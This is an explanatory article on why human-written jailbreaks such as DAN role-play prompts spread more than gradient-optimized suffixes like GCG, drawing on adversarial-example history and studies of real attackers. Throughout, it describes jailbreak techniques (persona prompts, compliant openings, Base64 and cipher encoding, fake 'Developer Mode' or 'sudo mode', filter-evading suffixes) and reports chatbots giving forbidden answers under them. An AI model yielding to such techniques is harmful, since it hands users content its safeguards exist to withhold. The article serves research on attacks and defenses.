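# Why human-written jailbreaks outpaced gradient-based attacks in real-world misuse

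## What jailbreaks, optimized suffixes and threat models are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) described an algorithm that produces jailbreaks automatically by searching for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that a user can paste after a harmful request. These strings drew forbidden answers from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, more rarely, Anthropic's Claude 2. Yet the jailbreaks that spread among users were still written in plain language, such as role-play prompts that tell the model to act as a character without rules. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues,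 2025) that hand-made prompts still circulated on online forums far more widely than machine-made strings.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

To build a chatbot, a developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, and some of it is objectionable. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and decline certain requests, usually through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

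Safety training does not delete what the base model learned. A chat model computes a probability for every possible next token, and safety training makes a refusal the probable opening when a request resembles the harmful ones in the training data. The model has no check that blocks these requests the way a login page blocks a wrong password, so an input that shifts the probabilities can change the answer.

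Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much a model's refusals depend on the first words of its answer. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced the base model to begin each answer with an apology and a refusal, that share fell to 2.1%, because a text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Forcing the safety-trained models to begin with a few words of a harmful answer raised their chance of continuing it from near zero to over 50%. Six small training updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

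Those were small open models, and developers have since changed their methods. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow in this sense, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this claim.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two weaknesses to explain why ordinary language can shift the probabilities. In "competing objectives", the prompt makes safety training conflict with the training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. The best-known role-play prompt, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), gives the model dense instructions for playing a character and asks it to begin its answer in the character's name, after which a refusal would be an odd continuation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a simpler example, a request that claims an educational or research purpose. In "mismatched generalization",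 the model's abilities extend further than its safety training. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form, so the refusal did not carry over.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building attacks based on it. One attack told GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic, compliant opening, and GPT-4 produced harmful answers. When a neutral greeting replaced that opening, the harmful answers stopped. Zou and colleagues' algorithm also relies on compliant openings, searching for strings that make them more probable. Gibberish and role-play can therefore exploit the same weakness, which alone does not explain why users adopted role-play and not gibberish.

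A commercial chatbot also has components besides its model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, lists filters that screen a user's message before it reaches the model and others that check the answer before the user sees it. A prompt that would defeat the model can therefore still fail if a filter blocks the prompt or the answer.

### Who writes the attack and what it looks like

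Jailbreaks fall into three families. A human-written jailbreak is a prompt in ordinary language that uses a persona, a false pretext or persuasion. An optimized suffix comes from an algorithm that tries out tokens and keeps those that bring the model closer to compliance. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 algorithm, picks candidate tokens using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would alter the output. An LLM-written jailbreak comes from another language model, which drafts a readable prompt, receives a score for the target's answer and revises the prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides them in much the same way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, into manual methods, optimization-based attacks and automated model-based red teaming.

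NIST's manual group, however, includes encodings such as Base64 and Morse code as well as role-play. People came up with these encoding attacks, but the encoded prompts are not plain language. Discussions of jailbreaks often confuse who produces an attack with what it looks like.

| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| A person devises it | Role-play personas such as DAN and AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") | Requests in a cipher or in Base64 |
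| A machine produces it | AutoDAN's evolved prompts; prompts that another language model writes | GCG's suffixes |

*TERM* (2026) proposes a defense and tests it on attacks from all four cells: AIM, a cipher, AutoDAN and GCG. The plain-language prompts that remained in use after the excitement of 2023 belong only to the top left cell.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, including outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty program (which rewards people for reporting flaws) and staff of the British and American AI safety institutes. Because 19 of the 28 rely on ciphers, the collection is good evidence of human skill but poor evidence for role-play. Conversely, a fluent prompt may not be a person's work. AutoDAN's prompts read as normal English, but a genetic algorithm produces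 them by breeding variants of a prompt and keeping the ones that work best.

Many attacks also combine manual and automated work. AutoDAN and LAA both start from handwritten jailbreaks. LAA wraps a request in a prepared template and then uses random search to find a suffix, so it is optimized but not gradient-based. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 methods on eight models and found LAA the most effective. Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that leads up to the harmful request through several innocuous-looking messages, began as a manual technique, and its inventors then automated it with a language model. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks, handles this overlap by recording how an attack is produced separately from its type.

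### Access, transfer and the measures

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and gradients, as does anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama 2. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like a person typing into ChatGPT. Role-play needs only black-box access, but GCG's search needs white-box access, which, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, most commercial systems do not give.

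Attackers can get around this obstacle through transfer, which means building the attack on an open model and using it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues tuned a suffix on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested it on other models with 388 harmful requests. It succeeded on 47.4% of the requests against GPT-3.5 and 1.8% against Claude 2.

Such percentages are attack success rates (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{test requests that got a harmful answer}}{\text{all test requests}}$$

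If 40 of 100 requests get a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%, but studies differ on which answers count as harmful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early study of defenses against GCG, counted an attack as successful when the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so even a rambling, useless reply could count as a success. Wei and colleagues checked whether the reply was on topic but not whether it was accurate. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 check each reply on three points, including whether it gave the information the attacker wanted, and its verdicts matched human labels in 94.84% of 640 sampled cases.

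The success rate also depends on the number of tries. The 47.4% for GPT-3.5 comes from a single suffix. When Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted a request as a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 86.6%. Some questions also succeed without any attack, as Chu and colleagues' forbidden questions did 31% of the time on Llama 2, the most secure model in their test. Success rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, even when they are all called ASR.

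Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of *W* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=1}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/W}$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; if every token had one in ten thousand, it is 10,000. Ordinary sentences score low and gibberish scores high, so a provider can reject messages above a threshold. An attacker who knows about the filter can make the search skip any token that would trip it. An attack that someone designs against a particular defense in this way is an adaptive attack.

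A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. One example is a fraudster with a free chatbot account, one evening and no programming skill. Another is a laboratory with the model's weights and a rack of processors. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who had only a chat interface and could not edit the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or earlier messages. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with white-box access who can send only one message, which must pass a perplexity filter. Multi-turn jailbreaks fall outside that threat model, so a test based on it cannot measure how dangerous they are. Microsoft's red team uses a broader description that covers the whole product, the person using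 it, their techniques, the weakness and the resulting harm, and it includes people who mean no harm.

### Three meanings of "outpaced"

The claim that human-written jailbreaks outpaced optimized ones can mean three things, and one can be true while another is false. It can mean that human-written jailbreaks appear more often in real use, that they succeed more often against deployed products, or that attackers need fewer resources for each success.

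Only records of what people did, such as collections of shared prompts, chat logs and providers' abuse reports, can settle how often each kind of attack occurs. The best-known collection is from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. It shows which prompts people thought worth sharing, but not how many people used one to do harm or computed a suffix privately. The collection is also old, but *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) still relies on it to argue that the real threat is wider than optimized suffixes. Competitions are a weaker guide. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzed, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the adversarial conversations,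 but the players lacked the time and resources for optimization, so we can infer little from the figure about what attackers would choose freely.

Comparing how well attacks work against deployed products requires a controlled test with the same requests, judge and target, and with the target's filters switched on. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who have attacked more than 100 products, say that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Their judgment deserves weight, but it is not a controlled test. Boreiko and colleagues did run a controlled comparison, and its results point the other way. With the perplexity filter on, a random-search attack had an average success rate of 82% across ten open models, compared with 24% for an adapted GCG and 13% for PAIR, in which a language model writes the prompts. But the comparison covered five automated attacks on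 open models and included no purely human-written prompts or commercial products, so it cannot show whether human-written prompts work better than gradient-based attacks against ChatGPT.

An attacker spends computing time, queries and skill and risks losing an account, and all of these have to be counted per success. An attempt that takes ten minutes and works one time in five takes fifty minutes per success on average. Xu and colleagues judge that attacks on whole prompts need fewer queries and less computation per candidate than attacks that work token by token. Zou and colleagues complained that handmade jailbreaks take substantial manual effort and are brittle. Both can be right, because writing a prompt takes effort but copying it takes almost none. A suffix that works on many requests is just as easy to copy, provided that it still works on the model the copier wants to attack.

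## Before ChatGPT: what research on adversarial examples led people to expect

The expectation that attackers would compute gradients comes from earlier research on image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier return the wrong label. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by three conditions: the classifier labels the original input correctly, the altered input still has the same true label, and the classifier gets the altered input wrong.

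### How the gradient finds the change

When a developer trains an image classifier, a number called the loss measures how wrong its answers are. The developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker who has the model can instead compute the gradient with respect to the image, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attacker then changes each pixel in the direction that raises it.

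The simplest version is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its true label, *θ* the model's weights, *J* the loss and *ε* the size of the change. Because the formula keeps only the sign of the gradient, almost every pixel value moves by the same small amount. To a first approximation the loss rises by

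$$\Delta J \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A 224-by-224-pixel color image has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see in each value can add up to a large change in the model's loss.

This method takes one step. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes two stronger methods that take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and trimming the result so that no value differs from the original by more than *ε*. Like GCG's suffixes, the altered picture may also work against a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

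### How the gradient-computing attacker became the default

Researchers had been attacking machine learning systems for nearly a decade before 2013, when Biggio and colleagues published a paper on evading classifiers after training. Apruzzese and colleagues credit the field's popularity to another 2013 paper, presented at a conference in 2014, in which Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks can be fooled too. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that the early observations in deep networks had no security motivation, and that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small perturbations as a toy problem on which progress would be easy to measure.

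The toy problem turned into a standard contest. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defenses. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may add any perturbation *δ* whose size, by some mathematical measure, stays below *ε*. In practice many researchers modeled the attacker as a gradient-based search for the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta, y)$$

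The usual score was the model's accuracy on the perturbed pictures. It gave every research group the same number to improve.

Gradient attacks became even more important after weak tests made many defenses look stronger than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defenses that seemed strong only because they stopped the standard gradient methods from working. They found three ways around such defenses and circumvented seven of the nine they examined, all accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. Including results from two earlier papers by Carlini and Wagner, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defenses that had proved weaker than their inventors reported. Researchers then had good reason to test new defenses against an attacker who knew the model and computed its gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy still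 call gradient attacks the de facto benchmark because, they argue, these attacks represent a theoretical worst case.

Some researchers blurred the difference between a worst case in a test and a forecast of what criminals would do. Gilmer and colleagues quote papers that called small perturbations a "major security concern" in real applications. The clearest forecast came from the consultancy Gartner, outside the research field. Apruzzese and colleagues report that in 2020 Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. But Biggio, one of the founders of the field, said in a public exchange with staff of the security company Sophos in July 2022 that his group had never thought of bypassing a real antivirus product and had only wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others.

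### Gilmer and colleagues' objection

Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, doubted that the standard rules in adversarial example research described any real attacker. They sorted attackers by the inputs each could submit and looked for a real case of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found no compelling one |
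| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks unsuspicious to a person | Someone on a blacklist wears a disguise that must satisfy both a camera and the guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | A spammer's message must still advertise; malware must still run |
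| Any input at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes faces |

The first row is closest to the standard rules, and it is the only one without a real case. A pirate's audience will tolerate odd cropping, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible.

Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers warned that an attacker could subtly alter a sign so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, regardless of lighting or viewing angle. Signs also blow over on their own, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues made similar arguments about facial recognition, where a good prosthetic disguise fools the guard as well as the camera, and about license plates, where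 an attacker could use a clear spray that overexposes the photograph.

The usual mathematical measures of a perturbation's size did not fit the stated aim either. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a large perturbation by these measures, though people barely notice it. Other pictures at the same mathematical distance from the original can look very different from it.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. Every defense the paper surveyed was vulnerable to this, since none had perfect accuracy. Several defenses made the attack easier by reducing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

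Gilmer and colleagues then ran a small experiment on the best defense for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defense under the standard rules. When they altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit perfectly legible, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across the picture also worked, with a median of six tries per error and no access to the model. MNIST is a very simple dataset and the attackers were the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show how often such attacks happen. It does show that a defense that held under the standard rules could fail against simple changes outside them.

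Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper who had helped invent the sign method, disagreed with part of its argument. He objected to the idea that a model with more errors overall is easier to attack. For security, he wrote, it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and carry them over to other models. Gradient attacks do well on all three criteria. The two positions are compatible, since a gradient may be a reliable way to find errors even if attackers who can succeed by simpler means don't need it. Finding out which attackers could do so required looking at real attacks. Two years later, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), researchers still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to real deployments.

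### Looking for gradients in real attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues took up the question after a seminar on machine learning security in Germany in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The team combined university researchers with staff from Meta, the security firm Robust Intelligence, and the antivirus maker Norton's research group. They wrote the paper that year and presented it in February 2023. Its evidence therefore predates almost all experience with ChatGPT, and none of its case studies concerns chatbots.

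They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their talk, they said they had found no evidence of any real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. These results alone are weak evidence, since the database holds only what somebody noticed and reported, and a victim may never learn how an attacker got past a classifier.

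So the researchers asked a cybersecurity company for data from a working phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognize fake login pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages. It marked 9,174 as uncertain, because their scores were neither clearly safe nor clearly malicious, and passed them to human analysts. The researchers restricted their search to pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted web domains. Two researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The rest had uncertain scores for other reasons, such as a company's new logo.

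The 100 candidate phishing pages used old tricks, none of which requires a gradient. Attackers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. They had left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Others stretched the logo, swapped it for another, laid patterns behind it or misspelled words such as "password". The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these against text-recognition software for decades.

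The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A page that fooled the detector completely, as a skilled attacker with gradients would intend, would have received a confident "safe" score and never reached the analysts. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and work to some degree, but it cannot rule out that some attackers used better methods. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain even about the 100 pages, because a lucky guess and a computed perturbation can look alike, and the only sure method would be to ask the attacker.

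#### Why a real system is harder to attack with gradients

A second case study, of how Facebook stops spam, offers a reason why attackers would not bother with gradients. In the usual research setup, an attacker sends content to one classifier, sees whether it passes, and tries again. Facebook uses four layers:

1. The automation layer checks whether a script or bot is acting, and so cuts off attackers who send many queries in a short time.
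2. The access layer checks whether the account or permission is genuine.
3. The activity layer looks for behavior that differs from a normal user's, such as posting very fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, and this is where the deep learning models that researchers usually attack do most of their work.

A spammer has to get past all four layers. One who fails usually can't tell which layer caught the post, and Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle or wait. A perturbation that fools the image classifier doesn't stop Facebook from detecting a fake account. A reviewer of the paper objected that a careful spammer could behave like an ordinary user. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed, but answered that a single spam post earns very little, so spammers have to post in bulk, and few will make the effort to imitate ordinary users carefully.

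#### What the contests show about cost

The third case study is a contest from August and September 2021. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same but got past seven detectors. They could not see inside the detectors, which returned only a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got the perfect score of 70, and the organizers ranked them by how few queries they had used.

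| Place | Queries | Last submission | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 | Two Kaspersky scientists, using expert knowledge of web pages |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 | One person, using expert knowledge |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably automated |

The winners used by far the fewest queries, but the lone contestant in third place finished a month earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that query counts, the usual measure of an attack's effort in research, leave out time and expertise.

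The contest's ranking favored teams that used few queries, which discouraged automated methods that need many, so the result doesn't show that human skill beats automation. The winners said they first considered querying the detectors heavily to build a copy and then attacking the copy, but dropped the plan when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the timing in this account, since the 608-query score had been public since day 12, but they too think the winners might have chosen the automated route if there had been no leaderboard. They add that this route may take less human effort. A criminal who pays nothing per query could reasonably prefer the fourth team's approach.

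A 2020 contest that used malware instead of phishing pages supports the simple methods more clearly. Contestants had to alter 50 malicious programs so that they still worked but got past several detectors. The winners hid each program inside a harmless one, and all 50 got past every detector. One of the detectors had won the defensive half of the contest and had stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted.

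In the Sophos exchange, Konstantin Berlin, the company's head of AI, wrote that computing an adversarial example takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable mark. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Berlin offered no data, and his company sells defenses. Still, his argument differs from the common one that gradients take too much computing power, and it would apply to any attack that leaves a recognizable pattern.

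#### What researchers were studying meanwhile

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, 63% ran their experiments on images, and 20% tested a system in real use. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defense in dollars, and those counted only expenses. None measured human effort. The researchers said the individual papers were correct but objected to the blind spots they left as a group, and recommended that threat models include the costs to both attackers and defenders.

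The title, a saying in quotation marks, sounds more certain than the paper, which ends with the remark that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet!"

### What later researchers made of the claim

Later work on network intrusion detection, in which software watches traffic for signs of an attack, mostly supports the claim by explaining why using gradients would be impractical there. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023, revised March 2026) describes the obstacles. An outsider cannot see the model, does not know which features of the traffic it uses, and gets no response from it. The attacker also has to change real packets without breaking the connection or the attack itself, a constraint that does not arise when changing pixels. Retraining the model keeps changing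 its gradients, and in their experiments it made gradient attacks less effective. Some researchers assume an attacker who has broken into the system and can query the detector freely, but elShehaby and Matrawy answer that such an attacker could simply try things until one worked.

elShehaby and Matrawy's second paper, from May 2026, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. That statement is narrower than the slogan, and the case studies in the cited paper covered spam, phishing and malware. Neither of elShehaby and Matrawy's two papers reports new evidence of what attackers do. In the second, they tested about 2,200 model configurations against gradient attacks, although they called the necessary access highly unrealistic. They reasoned that a design that holds up against attackers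 with that much access should do better in practice.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks a commercial malware detector with GCG, the algorithm behind the 2023 jailbreak suffixes. To allow for the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients, it also considers an attacker who changes the file at random, keeps the best variant and repeats. This procedure is nearly the same as GCG's, which uses the gradient only to pick promising changes sooner. Attackers without gradients could therefore still use automated search.

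Attackers usually can't get the weights of a commercial chatbot, just as they can't get those of an intrusion detector. But a chatbot user can read the whole answer within seconds and then try a different wording. Spammers on Facebook and intruders on a company's network get far less feedback, which makes guessing much harder for them.

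## December 2022 to 2023: users write and share their own jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users began posting jailbreaks for it on Reddit and Discord almost immediately. The most famous, the DAN prompt, told ChatGPT to pretend to be another AI that had broken free of its rules. It appeared on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT on December 15, according to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. Most accounts credit a Reddit user called walkerspider, an electrical engineering student who told Business Insider that the first version took him about an hour. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the first guide to a different user, Seabout.

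Walkerspider said he had seen others on the forum make "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one, without restrictions that he thought also blocked harmless content. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he and other early users got DAN to, among other things, blame the CIA for killing President Kennedy, give an exact date when AI would outgrow human control, and explain the order in which to pull out a person's teeth to cause the most pain. This was mostly mischief, and little of it would have helped a criminal.

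### Versions and patches

OpenAI changed ChatGPT to block the prompt, and users rewrote the prompt to get around the changes. On February 4, 2023, a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0. Gorrell's *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* described the prompt's method as scaring the chatbot with the threat of extinction. As proof that the prompt worked, its creator offered an answer that endorsed racial violence and another that claimed the Earth looks purple from space. By this standard, a jailbreak worked if ChatGPT said something it normally would not, whether or not the answer was useful.

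Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, measured how four versions of DAN performed. They wrote 40 questions on eight topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited and asked each question five times with each version, for 200 attempts per version. ChatGPT answered every question on two of the topics, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, with or without a jailbreak prompt. Those two topics account for 50 of each version's successes, so the last column leaves them out.

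| Version | Date given by Liu and colleagues | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes in the 150 attempts on the other six topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | February 25, 2023 | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | February 25, 2023 | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | February 25, 2023 | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | March 6, 2023 | 200 | 150 |

Liu and colleagues attribute DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI's countermeasures. If they are right, the table shows how well each version had survived the patches by the time of the test, rather than how well it worked when new. The dates are unreliable, since three versions share one and DAN 5.0 was on Reddit three weeks before its listed date. They may record when somebody uploaded the prompts to the website the researchers took them from. Even so, users needed only about a month to get from DAN 5.0 to a version that never failed in the test.

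### What kinds of prompt people wrote

The website was Jailbreak Chat, where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Liu and colleagues took 78 prompts from it, up to late April 2023, and three of them sorted the prompts by hand into three classes, which can overlap:

- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation, for example by giving ChatGPT a character to play or a scientific experiment to run. It occurs in 76 of the 78 prompts.
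- Privilege escalation claims that the user has switched on a special mode in which the rules no longer apply. It occurs in 14.
- Attention shifting gives the model a different task, such as translating a text or working out what a program would print, and hides the question inside it. It occurs in five.

They suggest that pretending is the most common pattern because anyone can set up a game of make-believe. A translation trick requires knowing two languages, and a prompt that invokes "sudo mode" requires knowing that this is how administrators get full control of some computers. The trickier prompts also did worse in some cases. Prompts that wrapped the question in a program succeeded 69% of the time, the lowest rate of any pattern, because ChatGPT sometimes explained the program and ignored the question. That figure comes from only two prompts.

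Across all 78 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave prohibited answers in 87.2% of attempts. The paper's text attributes this figure to GPT-4, but its counts put GPT-4's rate at 74.6%. Excluding the two unguarded topics, the rates fall to about 83% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for GPT-4. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered only 8 of 150 attempts on the guarded topics. The experiment's 31,200 queries cost $402.21, a little over a cent each.

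These rates apply to preselected prompts. The researchers took the prompts from a site whose users voted for what worked, and kept only the ones they had checked. Someone writing a first jailbreak from scratch would probably have done worse.

### How far the prompts spread

In the largest field study of the period, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because the users who posted them had tagged them that way. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

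Of the 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak, 632 had posted only one, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most jailbreak writers were amateurs. Twenty-eight accounts, however, kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. One Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those came out. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT, where users could pick a ready-made prompt and a model to run it on.

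The study's 131 "communities" are groups of similar texts, not groups of people. The researchers compared every pair of prompts by the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, and grouped those that were close. Most groups were tiny and short-lived, lasting 42 days on average. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average and involved about 24 accounts each. One of them contains the original DAN prompt and its near copies, and gained no new prompts after October 2023. Prompts in another combine the DAN idea with a pretend "Developer Mode" and tell the model to make up an answer when it has none. They average 934 tokens, more than twice the length of those in the DAN group.

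Shen and colleagues' measurements only weakly support their suggestion that prompts spread because they work. Prompts from the 11 large groups averaged a 68.5% success rate on GPT-3.5, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from the small groups. Sixteen of those 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time, though few people had shared them.

The collection is good evidence of which prompts circulated and in what order they moved between sites, but even this record has gaps. Its earliest DAN prompt dates from January 8, 2023, more than three weeks after the first one on r/ChatGPT. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public because they feared OpenAI would notice, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The collection also came from places where people swapped written prompts, so it was likely to contain readable text.

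The collection is much weaker evidence of harm, because a forum post does not record what anyone did with the prompt. Shen and colleagues tested what the prompts could get a model to say, but they used questions written by GPT-4, not questions users had asked. Evidence about criminals comes from other records, mainly the misuse reports of 2025 and 2026. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) used 28 long interviews with people who deliberately attack chatbots to study their motives, which a prompt collection cannot show. Few of them could have been professionals in formal teams, because such teams barely existed at the time.

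### What users typed in private

Chat logs reflect actual use more closely than forum posts do. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and two other universities, searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations between chatbots and users who had not been asked to attack them.

The researchers took the one-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and sent each user's message to a model with light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 messages that drew a harmful answer. They identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 of these, then had GPT-4 search the rest for the same tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers merged into 5,688 distinct kinds. Earlier research had rarely covered some of these, such as opening with a content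 warning, blaming the model in advance for refusing, or presenting the request as a joke.

The researchers stress that their logs held far more distinct tactics than earlier collections, but the logs also held far more prompts. The 666 prompts they used from Shen and colleagues' data yielded 510 kinds of tactic, which is more per prompt than the logs did. The average forum prompt also combined slightly more tactics than the average message in the logs, 6.57 against 6.26. The logs therefore show that ordinary users tried many different tactics, but not that they were more inventive than the people on Discord.

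It is also unclear how many of these users meant to jailbreak anything. Somebody writing a violent story could send a message that a filter flags and a weak model answers badly. The search covered only single-message conversations, so it missed multi-turn jailbreaks, which people later used against stronger defenses.

### How well the shared prompts worked, and for how long

Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and tested them on six models. They tried each prompt five times with each of 30 questions in 13 prohibited areas, for a total of 107,250 samples per model.

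| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| Vicuna (open model) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The rates in the first column are high because the questions include areas such as legal opinions and political lobbying, which the models answered freely. Jailbreaks made a bigger difference on questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of these without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average one and all of them with the best. In the lobbying category, jailbreaks lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. One persona refused to write campaign emails because the task fell outside the character's purpose.

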